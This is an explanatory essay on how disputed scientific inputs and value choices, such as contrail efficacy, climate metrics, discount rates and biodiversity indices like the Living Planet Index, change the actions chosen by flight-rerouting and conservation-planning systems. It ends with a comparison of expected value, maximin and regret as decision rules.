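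CoCiP, the Contrail Cirrus Prediction model, then simulates the contrail's life. It checks whether the air is cold enough, moves each piece of contrail with the wind, lets the crystals slowly fall and widens the plume as it mixes with the air around it. At each step it estimates the *radiative forcing*, the net heat the contrail adds per square metre. Multiplying by the contrail's width and length and adding up over its lifetime gives the *energy forcing* in joules:

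energy forcing = ∫ forcing(t) × width(t) × length(t) dt

Several of CoCiP's settings are uncertain, such as how quickly crystals fall and how many particles the engine emits. Borella, Steer and colleagues ran the New York flight with 71 combinations of seven settings, and the estimated benefit of the detour stayed within 30% of its value under the default settings. They did not vary the model's equations, but they cite a comparison in which CoCiP's simulated contrails were optically thinner over their lifetimes than those of a more detailed model.

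#### What satellites add

Sonabend-W and colleagues checked contrail forcing in September 2026 without identifying individual contrails. They took a year of recorded flight paths over the Americas, moved each path with the wind for 12 hours, and measured how the heat and sunlight leaving the Earth changed where more paths had drifted. Their baseline was a weather reconstruction that contains no contrails. When they shuffled the flight paths at random, the effect fell to zero, as expected. When they added simulated contrails of known strength to the data, the method recovered that strength within its margin of error.

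Their estimate of heat trapping is 12% lower than CoCiP's (51.1 gigajoules per kilometre against 57.8), but their estimate of cooling is so much lower that net warming comes out somewhat higher. This is good evidence that contrails, including old, spread-out ones, warm on average.

The data cover one region and stop at 12 hours, and the method depends on having accounted for everything that affects both air traffic and cloud. The bigger limitation for a flight planner is that the result is an average over all flights, so it could be exactly right even if CoCiP identifies the wrong flights to move.

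#### From forcing to warming

A joule trapped by a contrail warms the surface less than a joule trapped by CO2, partly because contrails take up water that would otherwise have formed natural cirrus. *Effective* radiative forcing accounts for quick adjustments like this loss of natural cloud. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2025) cites an assessment by David Lee and colleagues that puts the effective forcing of contrails at 57 milliwatts per square metre, with a 90% range of 17 to 98. The CO2 that aviation has emitted accounts for about 31 to 38, so contrails have roughly half to three times the effective forcing of aviation's CO2.

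The surface may respond weakly even to the effective forcing. In *Contrail Cirrus Climate Impact*, Bickel, Ponater and colleagues (2025) compared a simulation with more CO2 to one with air traffic increased greatly, so that the contrail signal stood out from natural variability. For the same initial forcing, contrails had about 55% of the effective forcing of CO2, and each unit of effective forcing warmed the surface about 40% as much. Contrail forcing therefore warmed the surface about a fifth as much as equal initial CO2 forcing, an *efficacy* of 0.21. The statistical range is 0.10 to 0.32, which does not cover errors in the single climate model they used. In *The important role of feedback processes for contrail cirrus climate impact* (2025), the same team explains that CO2 warming reduces low and middle clouds, which adds to the warming, and that contrails concentrate their heating just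 below the contrail layer, well above the ground.

Two older estimates of efficacy are 0.31 and 0.59. The planning software in the American Airlines trial used 0.42, which Sankar and colleagues took from Lee's assessment. That number only converts forcing to effective forcing and leaves out the weak surface response. The satellite figure already includes some of the natural clouds' response, so multiplying it by 0.42 might count the same reduction twice.

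Scientists disagree about which of aviation's effects is larger. Bickel (2025) concluded in a talk that CO2 dominates when the effects are measured by surface temperature. *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance* projects that by 2050, without avoidance, contrails will have contributed 0.06°C of warming and aviation's CO2 0.04°C. This disagreement matters for deciding how much of aviation's climate budget to spend on contrails, but much less for a single route, where the choice is between one contrail and a little extra fuel.

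### Nine climate metrics and mostly the same route

The last step converts the contrail's effect into tonnes of CO2, and the result depends on the choice of climate metric. Borella and colleagues (2024) tested three metrics, each over 20, 50 and 100 years: the total forcing over the period, the temperature change in the final year, and the average temperature change over the period. For the hypothetical case described earlier, in which all 260,854 contrail-forming flights avoid their contrails but emit 1% more CO2, they counted the flights for which this would help the climate. The brackets in the table give the total benefit from rerouting all 260,854 flights.

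| Metric | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total forcing (mW/m² × years) | 75% (1.54) | 74% (1.58) | 73% (1.61) |
| Temperature in the final year (millionths of a degree) | 72% (4.88) | 70% (2.55) | 69% (1.90) |
| Average temperature (millionths of a degree) | 76% (36.1) | 75% (16.3) | 74% (9.27) |

The share of flights worth rerouting varies only from 69% to 76%. The benefit varies 2.6-fold with the horizon in the second row and 3.9-fold in the third. In the first row, the benefit hardly changes because a contrail's forcing ends within a day. The forcing from a tonne of CO2 grows with the horizon in that row, so the same contrail is equivalent to fewer tonnes at longer horizons.

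A typical flight in the data shows why the decision is so stable. It emits 53 tonnes of CO2 over the ocean and forms a contrail with the median energy, 29 gigajoules per kilometre. With the 100-year conversion factor that Borella, Steer and colleagues used, the contrail counts as about 22 tonnes of CO2, while burning 1% more fuel to avoid it adds about half a tonne. A metric would have to overstate the contrail's warming relative to that of CO2 by a factor of about 40 to reverse the choice.

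The metrics give different results on whether to avoid faint contrails. For the typical flight, these are contrails of 0.17 to 3.1 gigajoules per kilometre, at most about a ninth of the median. The ocean absorbs a contrail's heat and releases it over a few decades, after which the effect has almost gone. The detour's extra CO2 warms only slightly each year, but 30–40% of it is still in the air after a century. A 20-year metric counts much of the contrail's warming and only the beginning of the CO2's, so the detour comes out as less warming. A 100-year metric also counts the next 80 years of CO2 warming, so the detour can come out as more warming. The result reverses in this way in about 10% of cases.

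Getting those cases wrong has little effect on warming. When the metric is temperature in the hundredth year, the helpful detours together prevent 2.0 millionths of a degree of warming, while the harmful ones would add 0.1 millionths.

Other assumptions, such as how much extra fuel a detour burns, influenced the decision more than the choice of metric. With the same 100-year temperature metric, rerouting helps 80% of contrail-forming flights if it needs no extra fuel, 69% if it needs 1% more and 57% if it needs 5% more. The finding that metrics rarely matter applies to deciding whether a detour helps at all, but it may not hold when an airline reroutes only the best candidates. Borella and colleagues tested a strict filter that kept only strongly warming contrails whose avoidance did at least 100 times more good than harm. It selected 9.1% of contrail-forming flights, which accounted for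 47% of the total benefit, but the number selected depended heavily on the metric.

### The discount rate and the cost of contrails

Economists compare contrails and CO2 by their *social cost*, the present value of the future damage an emission causes. Johansson and colleagues used a model of the climate and the world economy to calculate the social cost of a year's contrails and of the same year's aviation CO2. The contrail cost was about 0.15 times the CO2 cost in their central case, and ranged from 0.075 to 0.57 times across three discount rates and three future temperature paths.

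Most of that spread comes from the discount rate *r*, which they build from three numbers:

r = ηg + δ

Here *g* is the forecast growth rate of consumption per person, about 1.9% a year in their model. δ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year later that it occurs, which is a moral question. η describes how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Evidence on how people behave can inform η, but it also reflects a view about inequality between generations. The low case has η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, which gives a discount rate of 2.0%. The high case has η = 1.45 and δ = 1.5%, which gives about 4.3%. The ratio is about six times higher in the high case, because a high rate shrinks the distant damage from CO2 much more than the early damage from contrails. It shrinks both, though, so a high ratio does not mean contrails do more damage in absolute terms.

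The temperature path, a forecast about emissions and policy, changes the ratio by less than half. The *damage function*, which converts warming into lost income, is disputed on empirical grounds. Replacing one published version with another more than triples the social cost of CO2, but it raises the cost of contrails by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The physical inputs affect the ratio most. When Johansson and colleagues added the uncertainty about forcing and efficacy, its range widened to roughly 0.02 to 2.

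Almost none of this changes the routes. With a 1% fuel penalty, rerouting helps 33% of all North Atlantic flights at the low discount rate, 34% at the medium one and 35% at the high one. A detour pays whenever the contrail costs more than 1% of the flight's CO2, and few flights are close to that line. (These are shares of all flights, so they are lower than the shares of contrail-forming flights above.)

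Another value choice, how confident policymakers must be that each detour helps, has a much larger effect. If they require 95% confidence, the share falls to 21–24%. Johansson and colleagues note that science alone cannot set this level of confidence or the discount rate. For this decision, the required level of confidence deserves more debate than the discount rate, which people have argued about for decades.

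### Testing one dispute at a time

These studies follow much the same procedure, and a designer can copy it:

1. List every input that competent people dispute, with the range of values they defend. Include value choices, and mark them as such.
2. Set everything to its best estimate and record which action the system selects.
3. Move one input across its range, rerun the system and compare the actions, not only the scores.
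4. Record whether the action changes, only the size of the benefit changes, or nothing changes. If actions change, note how many and how much they matter.

| Dispute and range tried | Effect on the route | Effect on the estimated benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of humid air, 50 forecasts for one flight | Detour does harm in 21 of 50 | Changes sign | Action changes |
| CoCiP settings, 71 sets for two flights | None | −30% to +44% | Size changes |
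| Efficacy, 0.05 to 1 | At most 25% fewer helpful detours | From a tenth to over 2.5 times | Mostly size |
| Climate metric, nine versions | 69–76% of contrail-forming flights | Up to 3.9-fold with the horizon | Mostly size |
| Extra fuel, 0–5% | 80% down to 57% of contrail-forming flights | Small change | Some actions change |
| Discount rate, 2.0–4.3% (value choice in part) | 33–35% of all flights | About sixfold, relative to CO2 | Mostly size |
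| Damage function, two versions | None | None, relative to CO2 | Nothing changes |
| Confidence required, best estimate or 95% (value choice) | From 33–35% to 21–24% of all flights | Falls as fewer flights reroute | Action changes |

The top row comes from a simulation by Borella, Steer and colleagues of a flight from London to Newark in December 2024. A wide humid region lay across its path, so the planner routed it north. In the default forecast, the detour saved 151 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The weather service also issues 50 equally likely versions of each forecast, and in 21 of them the detour increased warming. For the New York flight, every version showed a benefit. The Newark flight is an unusually bad case. Among the 137 flights with a predicted benefit above 100 tonnes, the average chance of harm was 5%.

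Some of this is noise that averages out over many flights, but the forecasts may also be consistently biased. Researchers already correct the humidity figures before running CoCiP, and Borella, Steer and colleagues had to use a correction that other scientists had fitted to reconstructed weather. In an article for GreenAir News, the climate scientists Shine and Lee argue that it will take many years of research to establish whether avoidance is viable, and that starting too early could increase aviation's climate impact. Keith Shine also co-wrote the nine-metric study, so he can accept that the metric is no obstacle and still think the forecasts are. *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance* argues, in effect, that delay poses a larger risk to the climate than the extra fuel does. This is a fair answer to worries about fuel but a weaker one to Shine and Lee, who doubt that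 the detours will reliably avoid the contrails.

#### Run the test on the real cost function

Most rows of the table compare one climate harm with another. A flight planner also weighs climate against money, so the size of the benefit can decide the route. Borella, Steer and colleagues priced fuel at $0.51 a kilogram, time at $0.51 a second and warming at $10 a tonne. At those prices, the New York detour costs about $260, including the charge for its extra CO2, and avoids $1,260 of contrail warming if contrail efficacy is 0.37, the value they used. At 0.10, the bottom of Bickel's range, the avoided warming would be worth $340, which is still more than the detour costs, so the route would not change.

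If the contrail had been a quarter as strong, avoiding it would be worth $315 at an efficacy of 0.37, and the aircraft would descend. At Bickel's central value of 0.21, avoiding it would be worth $179, and the aircraft would not descend. The efficacy dispute mostly changes the size of the benefit in the table, but in a planner that works in dollars it changes the route for every contrail of medium strength. The metric, the discount rate and even the damage function can also change the route if the designers use them to set the price of a tonne. A designer who relies on published sensitivity studies without checking what they hold fixed could easily miss these effects.

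### Disputes that combine and models that share a flaw

Changing one input at a time misses cases where two changes together reverse the decision. For example, a flight emits 53 tonnes of CO2 and leaves a weak contrail equivalent to 5 tonnes at an efficacy of 0.37. Avoiding the contrail is expected to take 1% more fuel, which emits about half a tonne. If the efficacy is really 0.10, the contrail is equivalent to 1.4 tonnes, so rerouting is still better. If the detour really needs 5% more fuel, it emits 2.7 tonnes, which is still less than 5. If both are true, the detour emits 2.7 tonnes to avoid 1.4, so rerouting is worse than keeping the original route.

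The usual remedy is to vary all the inputs together. Borella, Steer and colleagues combined their 71 model settings with the 50 forecasts, giving 3,550 estimates for each flight. The Newark detour did harm in 40.3% of them, close to the 42% found by varying the forecasts alone, so the two uncertainties barely interact for that flight. But they left out efficacy and the structure of CoCiP, which they say are hard to quantify for individual flights. A joint test needs a range for every input and covers only the uncertainties that someone has thought to include.

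Agreement can also mislead when the models share a flaw. The nine-metric study, the social-cost study and the simulated flights all take their contrails from CoCiP. The nine metrics are all applied to the same contrail data, so their agreement doesn't show that the data are right. The nine-metric study also treats its reconstructed weather as perfectly accurate. The satellite analysis is not fully independent either, because it takes its winds and its contrail-free baseline from the same weather reconstruction that drives CoCiP in the comparison. But its satellite measurements are independent, so it is still more useful than another run of CoCiP would be.

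One possible shared flaw is that CoCiP, in its usual form, lets contrails grow without drying the air around them, so several can draw on the same moisture. In *On the Weather Impact of Contrails* (2025), Schumann and Seifert connected CoCiP, which Schumann developed, to a weather model so that each could affect the other. The combined model sometimes became unstable when many thick contrails took up more water than the air contained, so they had to add a limit. The results were otherwise broadly consistent with those of the usual version, which is reassuring, but they covered only four forecasts of up to ten days.

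Testing one flight at a time is also harder to justify in crowded airspace. *CO2 equivalence metrics and contrail avoidance* (Borella, Boucher and colleagues, 2023) shows satellite estimates of a single outbreak of contrail cirrus that 15 to 20 flights formed together in June 2020. If one of those flights had flown another route, its neighbours' contrails might have taken up the moisture its contrail would have used, and the climate benefit would have been smaller than CoCiP's flight-by-flight estimate. In busy airspace, the planner would have to test groups of flights.

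## How the choice of biodiversity index changes a conservation plan

A planning system that chooses land to protect can select almost entirely different land when its designers swap one published biodiversity index for another. Changing the climate metric rarely changes a flight's route, but biodiversity indices have much less in common with each other than climate metrics do.

### What an index can measure

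Physicists can add up joules from any source, but ecologists have no common unit for an orchid, a herd of antelope and a healthy peat bog. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, cite a compendium of more than 570 biodiversity metrics. Here is one index of each main kind:

- Richness: *species richness* is the number of species in an area.
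- Abundance: the *Living Planet Index* tracks the average proportional change in the size of monitored vertebrate populations since 1970.
- Extinction risk: the *Red List Index* gives each species from 0 points (least concern) to 5 (extinct) and rescales the total, so that 1 means every species is of least concern and 0 means all are extinct.
- Intactness: the *Biodiversity Intactness Index* estimates how abundant an area's original species are, on average, compared with the same kind of land undisturbed.
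- Ecosystem condition: a *condition index* scores features such as soil carbon and tree cover against a reference state for that ecosystem, then averages the scores.

Total species richness can fall even as the species a project is meant to help increase. In *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (2025), Fletcher, Green and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird surveys from an abandoned farm in northeast England, where the aim was to let woodland return. Woodland birds increased in both species and numbers, but total richness fell because farmland birds left. A system that maximized total richness would have counted the project as a failure. Someone who cares most about farmland birds might also consider it a failure, because those birds were lost from the site.

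Species richness is also slow to show decline. It rises when a single individual of a new species arrives but falls only when a species loses its last local individual, so it can hold steady while most species' populations shrink. It remains popular because it is easy to measure and explain.

### Swapping indices within one planning problem

*Consequences of underexplored variation in biodiversity indices used for land-use prioritization* (2021) tests how the choice of index affects a land-use plan in Zambia. The researchers used a model that decides where farming should expand to do the least damage to biodiversity, and changed only how it measured biodiversity. They tried three published indices that each combine several measures, and a version of species richness that gives more weight to species with small ranges. Then they varied the inputs, such as which animals to count.

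They compared the resulting plans by *Jaccard similarity*, which is the area that both plans select divided by the area that at least one of them selects. Suppose two plans each convert 100 squares of a map to farmland and have 20 squares in common. At least one plan includes 180 squares, so the similarity is 20/180, or 11%. Identical plans score 100%, and plans that share half their squares score 33%. The last column of the table gives the study's averages as the number of squares that two 100-square plans would share.

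| What the researchers changed | Mean Jaccard similarity | Shared squares out of 100, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Published index | 0.3–3.7% | 1 to 7 |
| Group of animals | 5.0–13.5% | 10 to 24 |
| Measure of species richness | 15.6–33.7% | 27 to 50 |
| Method of combining layers, or map resolution | 40.9–67.5% | 58 to 81 |

Among the ingredients, the choice of animal group mattered most and map resolution least. Yet designers often choose the group without much thought, by using whatever data they have. A team could quickly decide to count only birds, then spend weeks on map resolution.

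Two random plans that each convert 7% of the land would have a similarity of about 3.6% by chance, so plans based on the published indices may agree about as well as random ones. How poor that agreement is depends on how much land the model converts.

Low overlap between two plans doesn't prove that the choice of index matters much for wildlife. If a country has many valleys of nearly equal value, the plans can pick different valleys and do almost equally well on either index. Designers can check this by scoring each plan on the index it was not built for. If a plan built for amphibians gets 95% of the best possible bird score, the plans mostly differ in which of the nearly equal valleys they pick, and either plan will do. If it gets 40%, somebody has to choose between birds and amphibians.

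### The dispute over the Living Planet Index

Choices within an index can matter as much as the choice between indices. The Zoological Society of London calculates the Living Planet Index, and WWF publishes it every two years. The 2026 edition gives an average decline of 73% in wildlife populations between 1970 and 2022. This figure is not the share of species or individual animals lost, as Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*.

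The Living Planet Index is also one of the optional indicators for the United Nations biodiversity framework, according to *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025). *How to reduce sampling error in species population monitoring* (Boyd, 2026) notes that targets for species abundance are becoming enforceable, so the arithmetic behind such indices deserves more scrutiny than it used to get.

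#### How the index works

The index team sets out its full method in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* (McRae, Marconi and colleagues, 2026). After removing duplicate and unsuitable records, the calculation goes like this:

1. If a population's record contains a zero, add 1% of its mean count to every figure in the record. Later steps use logarithms, and zero has none.
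2. Estimate the missing years. Records with six or more counts usually get a smooth curve, and shorter ones get straight lines on a logarithmic scale.
3. For each pair of consecutive years, calculate the growth rate λ = log₁₀(next year's population ÷ this year's). Cap it at 1 and −1, so that no population can grow or shrink more than tenfold in a year.
4. Average λ across the populations of each species, then across the species in each group of animals and region.
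5. Combine those groups with weights proportional to how many species each contains, and give land, freshwater and sea equal shares.
6. Start the index at 1 in 1970 and multiply it each year by 10 to the power of the average λ.

Averaging logarithms produces a geometric mean, so a population that doubles cancels out one that halves, whatever their sizes. If 10 frogs become 20 while 10,000 geese become 5,000, the average does not change. That is reasonable for an index meant to treat species equally, but a conservation plan optimized to raise the index would favor tiny populations that are cheap to double.

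#### The biases that critics alleged

In *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (2024), Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch argued that the index's method exaggerates declines. One of their main concerns was counts of zero in the population records. Researchers rarely start counting where there are no animals, but they may continue until none are left, so more records end with a zero than begin with one. When they removed the zeros, the index's final value rose from 32.7% of its 1970 level to 51.9%.

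They also pointed to very short records. Suppose two teams each survey a stable population of three animals twice. One team counts three and then five, while the other counts three and then one. Both second counts are off by two animals, but the first looks like growth by a factor of 1.67 and the second like a fall to a third. The geometric mean of these two ratios is about 0.75, so the index drops by a quarter even though the population hasn't changed.

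Small samples in the early years can have a lasting effect on the index because each year's value is calculated from the previous year's. In the data the critics used, a single declining population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe, North Africa and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. Removing those four records changed the region's final index from 0.826 to 1.721, or from a 17% decline to a 72% increase.

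The weights also make a large difference. The index team's own paper, *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017), reported a decline of 58% from 1970 to 2012 with weights for species richness and 20% without them.

#### One zero among ten populations

A single count of zero can have a large effect on a biodiversity index. Suppose ten species each have one monitored population of 100 animals, and the counts stay steady for four years. In the fifth year, nine populations grow to 110, and the count for the tenth is zero.

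The mean of the tenth population's non-zero counts is 100, so the method adds 1 to each figure. The record becomes 101, 101, 101, 101 and 1. Its last growth rate is log₁₀(1/101), or about −2.0, which the cap changes to −1. Each of the other populations has a growth rate of log₁₀(1.1), or 0.041. With equal weights, the average is:

λ = (9 × 0.041 − 1) ÷ 10 = −0.063

Ten to the power of −0.063 is about 0.865, so the index falls by 13.5%, while the total number of animals falls by 1%, from 1,000 to 990. Without the cap, the index would fall by 31%. If the analysts treated the zero as a missing count, the index would rise by 10%.

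The cap matters more here than the 1% rule, because adding any amount up to about 11% of the mean would still produce a drop of more than tenfold, which the cap would limit to the same −1.

A fall of 13.5% seems a defensible way to report a bad year if the tenth population has died out, but it is an error if the surveyors missed the animals, and the count alone is not enough to tell which happened.

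#### The defence and the reply

McRae and colleagues replied in a paper first posted in February 2025 and revised in March 2026. They pointed out that the critics had switched off the tenfold cap, which enlarged the effect of the critics' changes by about 9 percentage points. The index has not included the viper population since 2020. Starting the index in 1980, 1990 or 2000 gave average declines of 2.5–2.8% a year, close to the rate from 1970, which is good evidence against the concern that a few early records drive the global result.

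Defenders of the index argued for keeping zeros because some of them record local extinctions, and for keeping short records because much of the tropical data is short. The critics' full set of changes removed 79% of the land populations in the American tropics but only 18% of those in Europe, North Africa and northern Asia. An index without those populations would give more weight to places where declines have been milder.

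McRae and colleagues also reran the calculation on nearly the same data:

| Method | Decline from 1970 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 61.9% |
| Zeros treated as missing counts | 38.3% |
| Records cut at each zero, and those with fewer than five counts dropped | 16.3% |
| The same, with the tenfold cap switched on | 26.9% |

Their objections to the critics' method are fair, but even their milder treatment of the zeros reduces the estimated decline by more than a third.

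The critics, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova, answered the first version, *Maximising time-series inclusion reduces geographic and taxonomic biases*, in *Reply to: Maximising time-series inclusion* (2025). They agreed that zeros can be very informative, but argued that they do not belong in an average of growth rates. They wrote that the cap and any number that replaces a zero are inventions, and they would count extinctions separately. They said the team's decisions about short records, weights and zeros all push the index downwards, but conceded that they could not show that real declines are milder than the index suggests.

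The pattern they describe is a reason to check each choice, but it does not show that any choice is wrong. The index team had already said much the same, that a decision is not a mistake just because reversing it changes the number.

In a later paper, *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues, who include members of the index team, simulated stable populations and inserted zeros where they occur in the real database. The index then declined. Deleting the counts that are missing from the real database had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that zeros affect the index and that missing counts mostly don't. It is weaker evidence that the index is biased, because a population that drops to zero and stays there is no longer stable, and an index arguably should fall.

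Part of this dispute is about measurement, since better field notes could distinguish extinctions from animals that surveys missed. The rest is a conceptual disagreement about whether an average growth rate should include extinction at all. A designer who needs a target can avoid that disagreement by tracking the growth of surviving populations and the number of local extinctions separately.

### Minimum targets or a higher average

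Planners who agree on a list of species can still pursue different goals. They can guarantee every species a minimum amount of protected range, or they can raise the average *coverage* across species, where coverage is the share of a species' range that lies in protected land. Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues (2025) compared the two goals in *Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning*.

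The researchers used five datasets, ranging from 67 European tree species to 5,608 land mammal species worldwide. The program prioritizr found the smallest area that would protect a set share of every species' range, such as 10%, 20% or 30%. A second program, Zonation, ranked the whole landscape without minimum targets, and the researchers kept the top-ranked land up to the same total area.

Across all the tests, average coverage was 71% with Zonation and 40% with prioritizr's minimum targets. The gap was smallest for butterflies in Borneo (13% against 11%, with a 10% target) and largest for mammals (80% against 40%, with a 30% target). However, every species met its target in every prioritizr plan, whereas Zonation did not guarantee a minimum and sometimes left hard-to-cover species with little or no protection.

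The comparison is useful, but average coverage is close to what Zonation is designed to maximize, and one of Zonation's developers is a co-author. Prioritizr's objective gives no credit for protecting more of a species' range once the species has reached its target. Each program did well at its own task, so the result shows how much average coverage is lost by guaranteeing that species meet their targets, but not whether the guarantee is worth that loss. Zonation also tended to protect a larger share of the habitat of species with small ranges, so raising the average does not always mean less protection for rare species.

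### What CAPTAIN is rewarded for

CAPTAIN is conservation-planning software that uses *reinforcement learning*, which means it tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*. It trains on simulated regions divided into cells, where populations grow, spread and die as the climate changes and people disturb the land. A neural network uses data on each cell to decide which cells to protect within a budget. The simulation then runs forward, and the reward depends on the outcome.

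The researchers trained CAPTAIN with different rewards and compared each version with random protection over 250 simulations. When rewarded for preventing species loss, CAPTAIN protected 26% more species. When it was rewarded for saving species with high commercial value, such as timber trees, species losses were only 10.9% lower than with random protection. When it was rewarded for the amount of land protected, it bought the cheapest cells and protected 27.6% more cells, but species losses were 13.6% higher. With the last two rewards, species losses varied so much between simulations that they were not statistically distinguishable from those under random protection.

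Area alone can be a misleading measure of conservation progress. Governments have pledged to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030, and the easiest way to reach that target is to protect cheap land.

CAPTAIN also did well against Marxan, the most widely used planning software. With data on 1,517 tree species in Madagascar and a limited budget, it protected at least 10% of every species' range in 68% of runs, compared with at most 2% for Marxan. But Marxan normally minimizes the cost of meeting its targets, and the researchers had to adapt it to work with a fixed budget. Better optimization also doesn't settle which objective to use, since a more capable planner rewarded for protected area would just find cheap land faster.

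#### A blended reward

The 2026 version plans where to restore damaged land, and its reward blends three goals:

reward = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget

The biodiversity part has its own weights, which are 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 for the five categories of extinction risk. Having 30% of a critically endangered species' population on restored land therefore adds 64 times as much as having the same share of a species in the lowest-risk category. Ecologists can defend giving threatened species much more weight, but no measurement shows that the top weight should be 64 rather than 20.

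Silvestro and colleagues found in simulations that even a low or moderate weight on biodiversity helped threatened species a great deal, while carbon storage fell only slightly. This is a point in favour of blending goals, because the exact weights matter little when two goals barely conflict. Designers can check whether this holds by varying the weights.

More worryingly, the published formula can raise a species' score when individuals die. It divides the number of individuals on restored land by the total number alive. If 100 live on restored land and 900 elsewhere, the species scores 0.1. If 800 of those elsewhere die, it scores 0.5. CAPTAIN can only restore land, so it has little opportunity to raise scores this way, but a system that could also approve logging might score higher by allowing unrestored forest to be cut down. Dividing by the original population would remove the problem.

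### Planning with several indices

A designer who cannot settle on one index can run the optimizer with several:

1. Write down what the plan is for, and drop any index that does not measure it. Total richness was the wrong index for bringing back woodland birds.
2. Run the optimizer once with each remaining index, keeping the budget and costs the same.
3. Mark the land that every plan selects, the land that only some select and the land that none selects.
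4. Score every plan on every index, to find out which disagreements are near-ties.
5. Protect the land that every plan selects, and treat the rest as open.
6. For the open land, set a minimum for each index before trying to raise any average.

Setting a minimum score for each group avoids a common problem with blended scores. Suppose one plan scores 90 for birds and 10 for amphibians, and another scores 45 for each. An equal blend gives the first plan 50 and the second 45, so the optimizer picks the first plan, which leaves most of the amphibians unprotected. Equal weights imply that enough birds can make up for almost any loss of amphibians, though the designer may have chosen them to stay neutral. With a minimum of 30 for each group, only the second plan qualifies.

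Minimum targets also contain value choices, since someone has to pick the number. But these choices are easier to see and argue about, and when the targets are set too high, the planner cannot quietly trade one away. When Cavalcante and colleagues required full protection for the species with the smallest ranges, the software selected the entire study area for some datasets. A designer then has to say which minimum to lower. Strict minimums also greatly reduced average coverage in their tests, so it seems sensible to set minimums low and spend the rest of the budget on raising the average.

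A more serious objection is that the plans may share very few squares. If four plans each selected 100 squares and any two shared at most 7, as the Zambian figures suggest for published indices, all four could share no more than 7 and probably fewer. Protecting only the shared squares would then leave most of the plan undecided. Adding an index can remove squares from the shared set but can't add any, so the first step matters because one badly chosen index can exclude squares that all the others select.

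The land that no plan selects can be more useful. In Zambia the plans choose land to farm. On a map of 1,000 squares, four such plans would convert at most 400 between them, so at least 600 would stay wild under every index. Much of that agreement comes only from how little land each plan converts, but planners can still leave those squares alone without resolving the dispute. The contested squares need a formal decision rule, and planners may have to rerun the whole analysis when taxonomists split or merge species.

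## Choosing an action when scientific models conflict

When scientific models disagree about what an action will do, a designer needs a rule for choosing, and sensible rules can lead to different choices from the same numbers. In an invented example, a flight can take a full reroute that avoids all of a forecast contrail or a partial reroute that avoids most of it. Avoiding the contrail helps under model 1, where it would warm the planet strongly, but does harm under model 2, where it would cool the planet slightly. The two model columns give the tonnes of CO2-equivalent that each action saves compared with the original route.

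| Action | Saving under model 1 | Saving under model 2 | Average at equal weights | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reroute | +100 | −40 | **30** | −40 | 40 |
| Partial reroute | +70 | −15 | 27.5 | −15 | **30** |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 |

The averages are (100 − 40) ÷ 2 = 30 for the full reroute and (70 − 15) ÷ 2 = 27.5 for the partial one. Regret is the shortfall from the best result available under each model, which is 100 under model 1 and 0 under model 2. The partial reroute's regrets are 100 − 70 = 30 under model 1 and 0 − (−15) = 15 under model 2, so its largest regret is 30. The full reroute's regrets are 0 and 40, and those of no change are 100 and 0. The full reroute therefore has the highest expected value, the partial reroute has the smallest maximum regret, and leaving the flight alone has the best worst case.

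### Expected value and its weights

A designer who uses expected value gives each model a probability weight and chooses the action with the largest

expected saving = Σ weight(model) × saving(action, model)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2020) calls the general version of this rule, which uses desirability instead of tonnes, the orthodox theory. The rule suits contrails particularly well because the climate responds to the total across all flights. A tonne saved by one flight cancels a tonne added by another, so there is no obvious reason to be more cautious about one flight than the average warrants. If the weights are sound and the choice comes up many times, no other rule can be expected to save more.

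The weights, however, may be arbitrary. If model 1 has weight *p*, the full reroute is worth 140*p* − 40 tonnes and the partial one 85*p* − 15. Keeping the original route is best when *p* is below about 18%, the partial reroute is best from there to about 45%, and the full reroute is best above that. Equal weights put *p* at 50%, just inside the range where the full reroute is best. Suppose another team publishes a second version of model 2 with nearly the same equations. A planner that weights every published model equally would cut model 1's weight to a third. The full reroute would then be worth 6.7 tonnes and the partial one 13.3, so the planner would switch to the partial reroute even though nobody had learned anything new about contrails.

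Designers can limit this problem by reporting the model weights at which the choice switches. If one scientist gives model 1 a weight of 60% and another gives it 90%, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because both weights lead to the full reroute. The switching points also help people check choices made without probabilities. Someone who picks the partial reroute this way is acting as if model 1 had a weight between 18% and 45%, and can ask whether that weight seems right.

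### The best worst case

The best-worst-case rule, or *maximin*, selects the action with the largest

minimum over models of saving(action, model)

Choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome across the models requires no weights, and it guarantees a minimum outcome under every model considered. This is attractive when a bad outcome would be irreversible. If one of two credible models predicts that a land-use plan will wipe out the last population of a species, a planner may reasonably reject the plan without deciding whether that model deserves a weight of 10% or 30%.

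Applied to contrails, maximin leads to inaction. Most detours burn extra fuel, so they do harm under any model in which the contrail would not have warmed the planet. Maximin would reject a detour that saved 10,000 tonnes under model 1 and added one tonne under model 2. Adding models makes this worse, since another model can lower an action's worst case but never raise it.

Some of the paralysis comes from counting savings relative to the original route, which gives doing nothing a score of zero under every model. Suppose the original route causes 150 tonnes of warming under model 1 and 50 under model 2. The full reroute causes 50 tonnes under model 1 and 90 under model 2, and the partial reroute causes 80 and 65. Measured by total warming, the worst cases are 150 for no change, 90 for the full reroute and 80 for the partial one, so maximin selects the partial reroute even though nothing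 physical has changed. Expected value and regret give the same ranking whether the designer counts savings or total warming.

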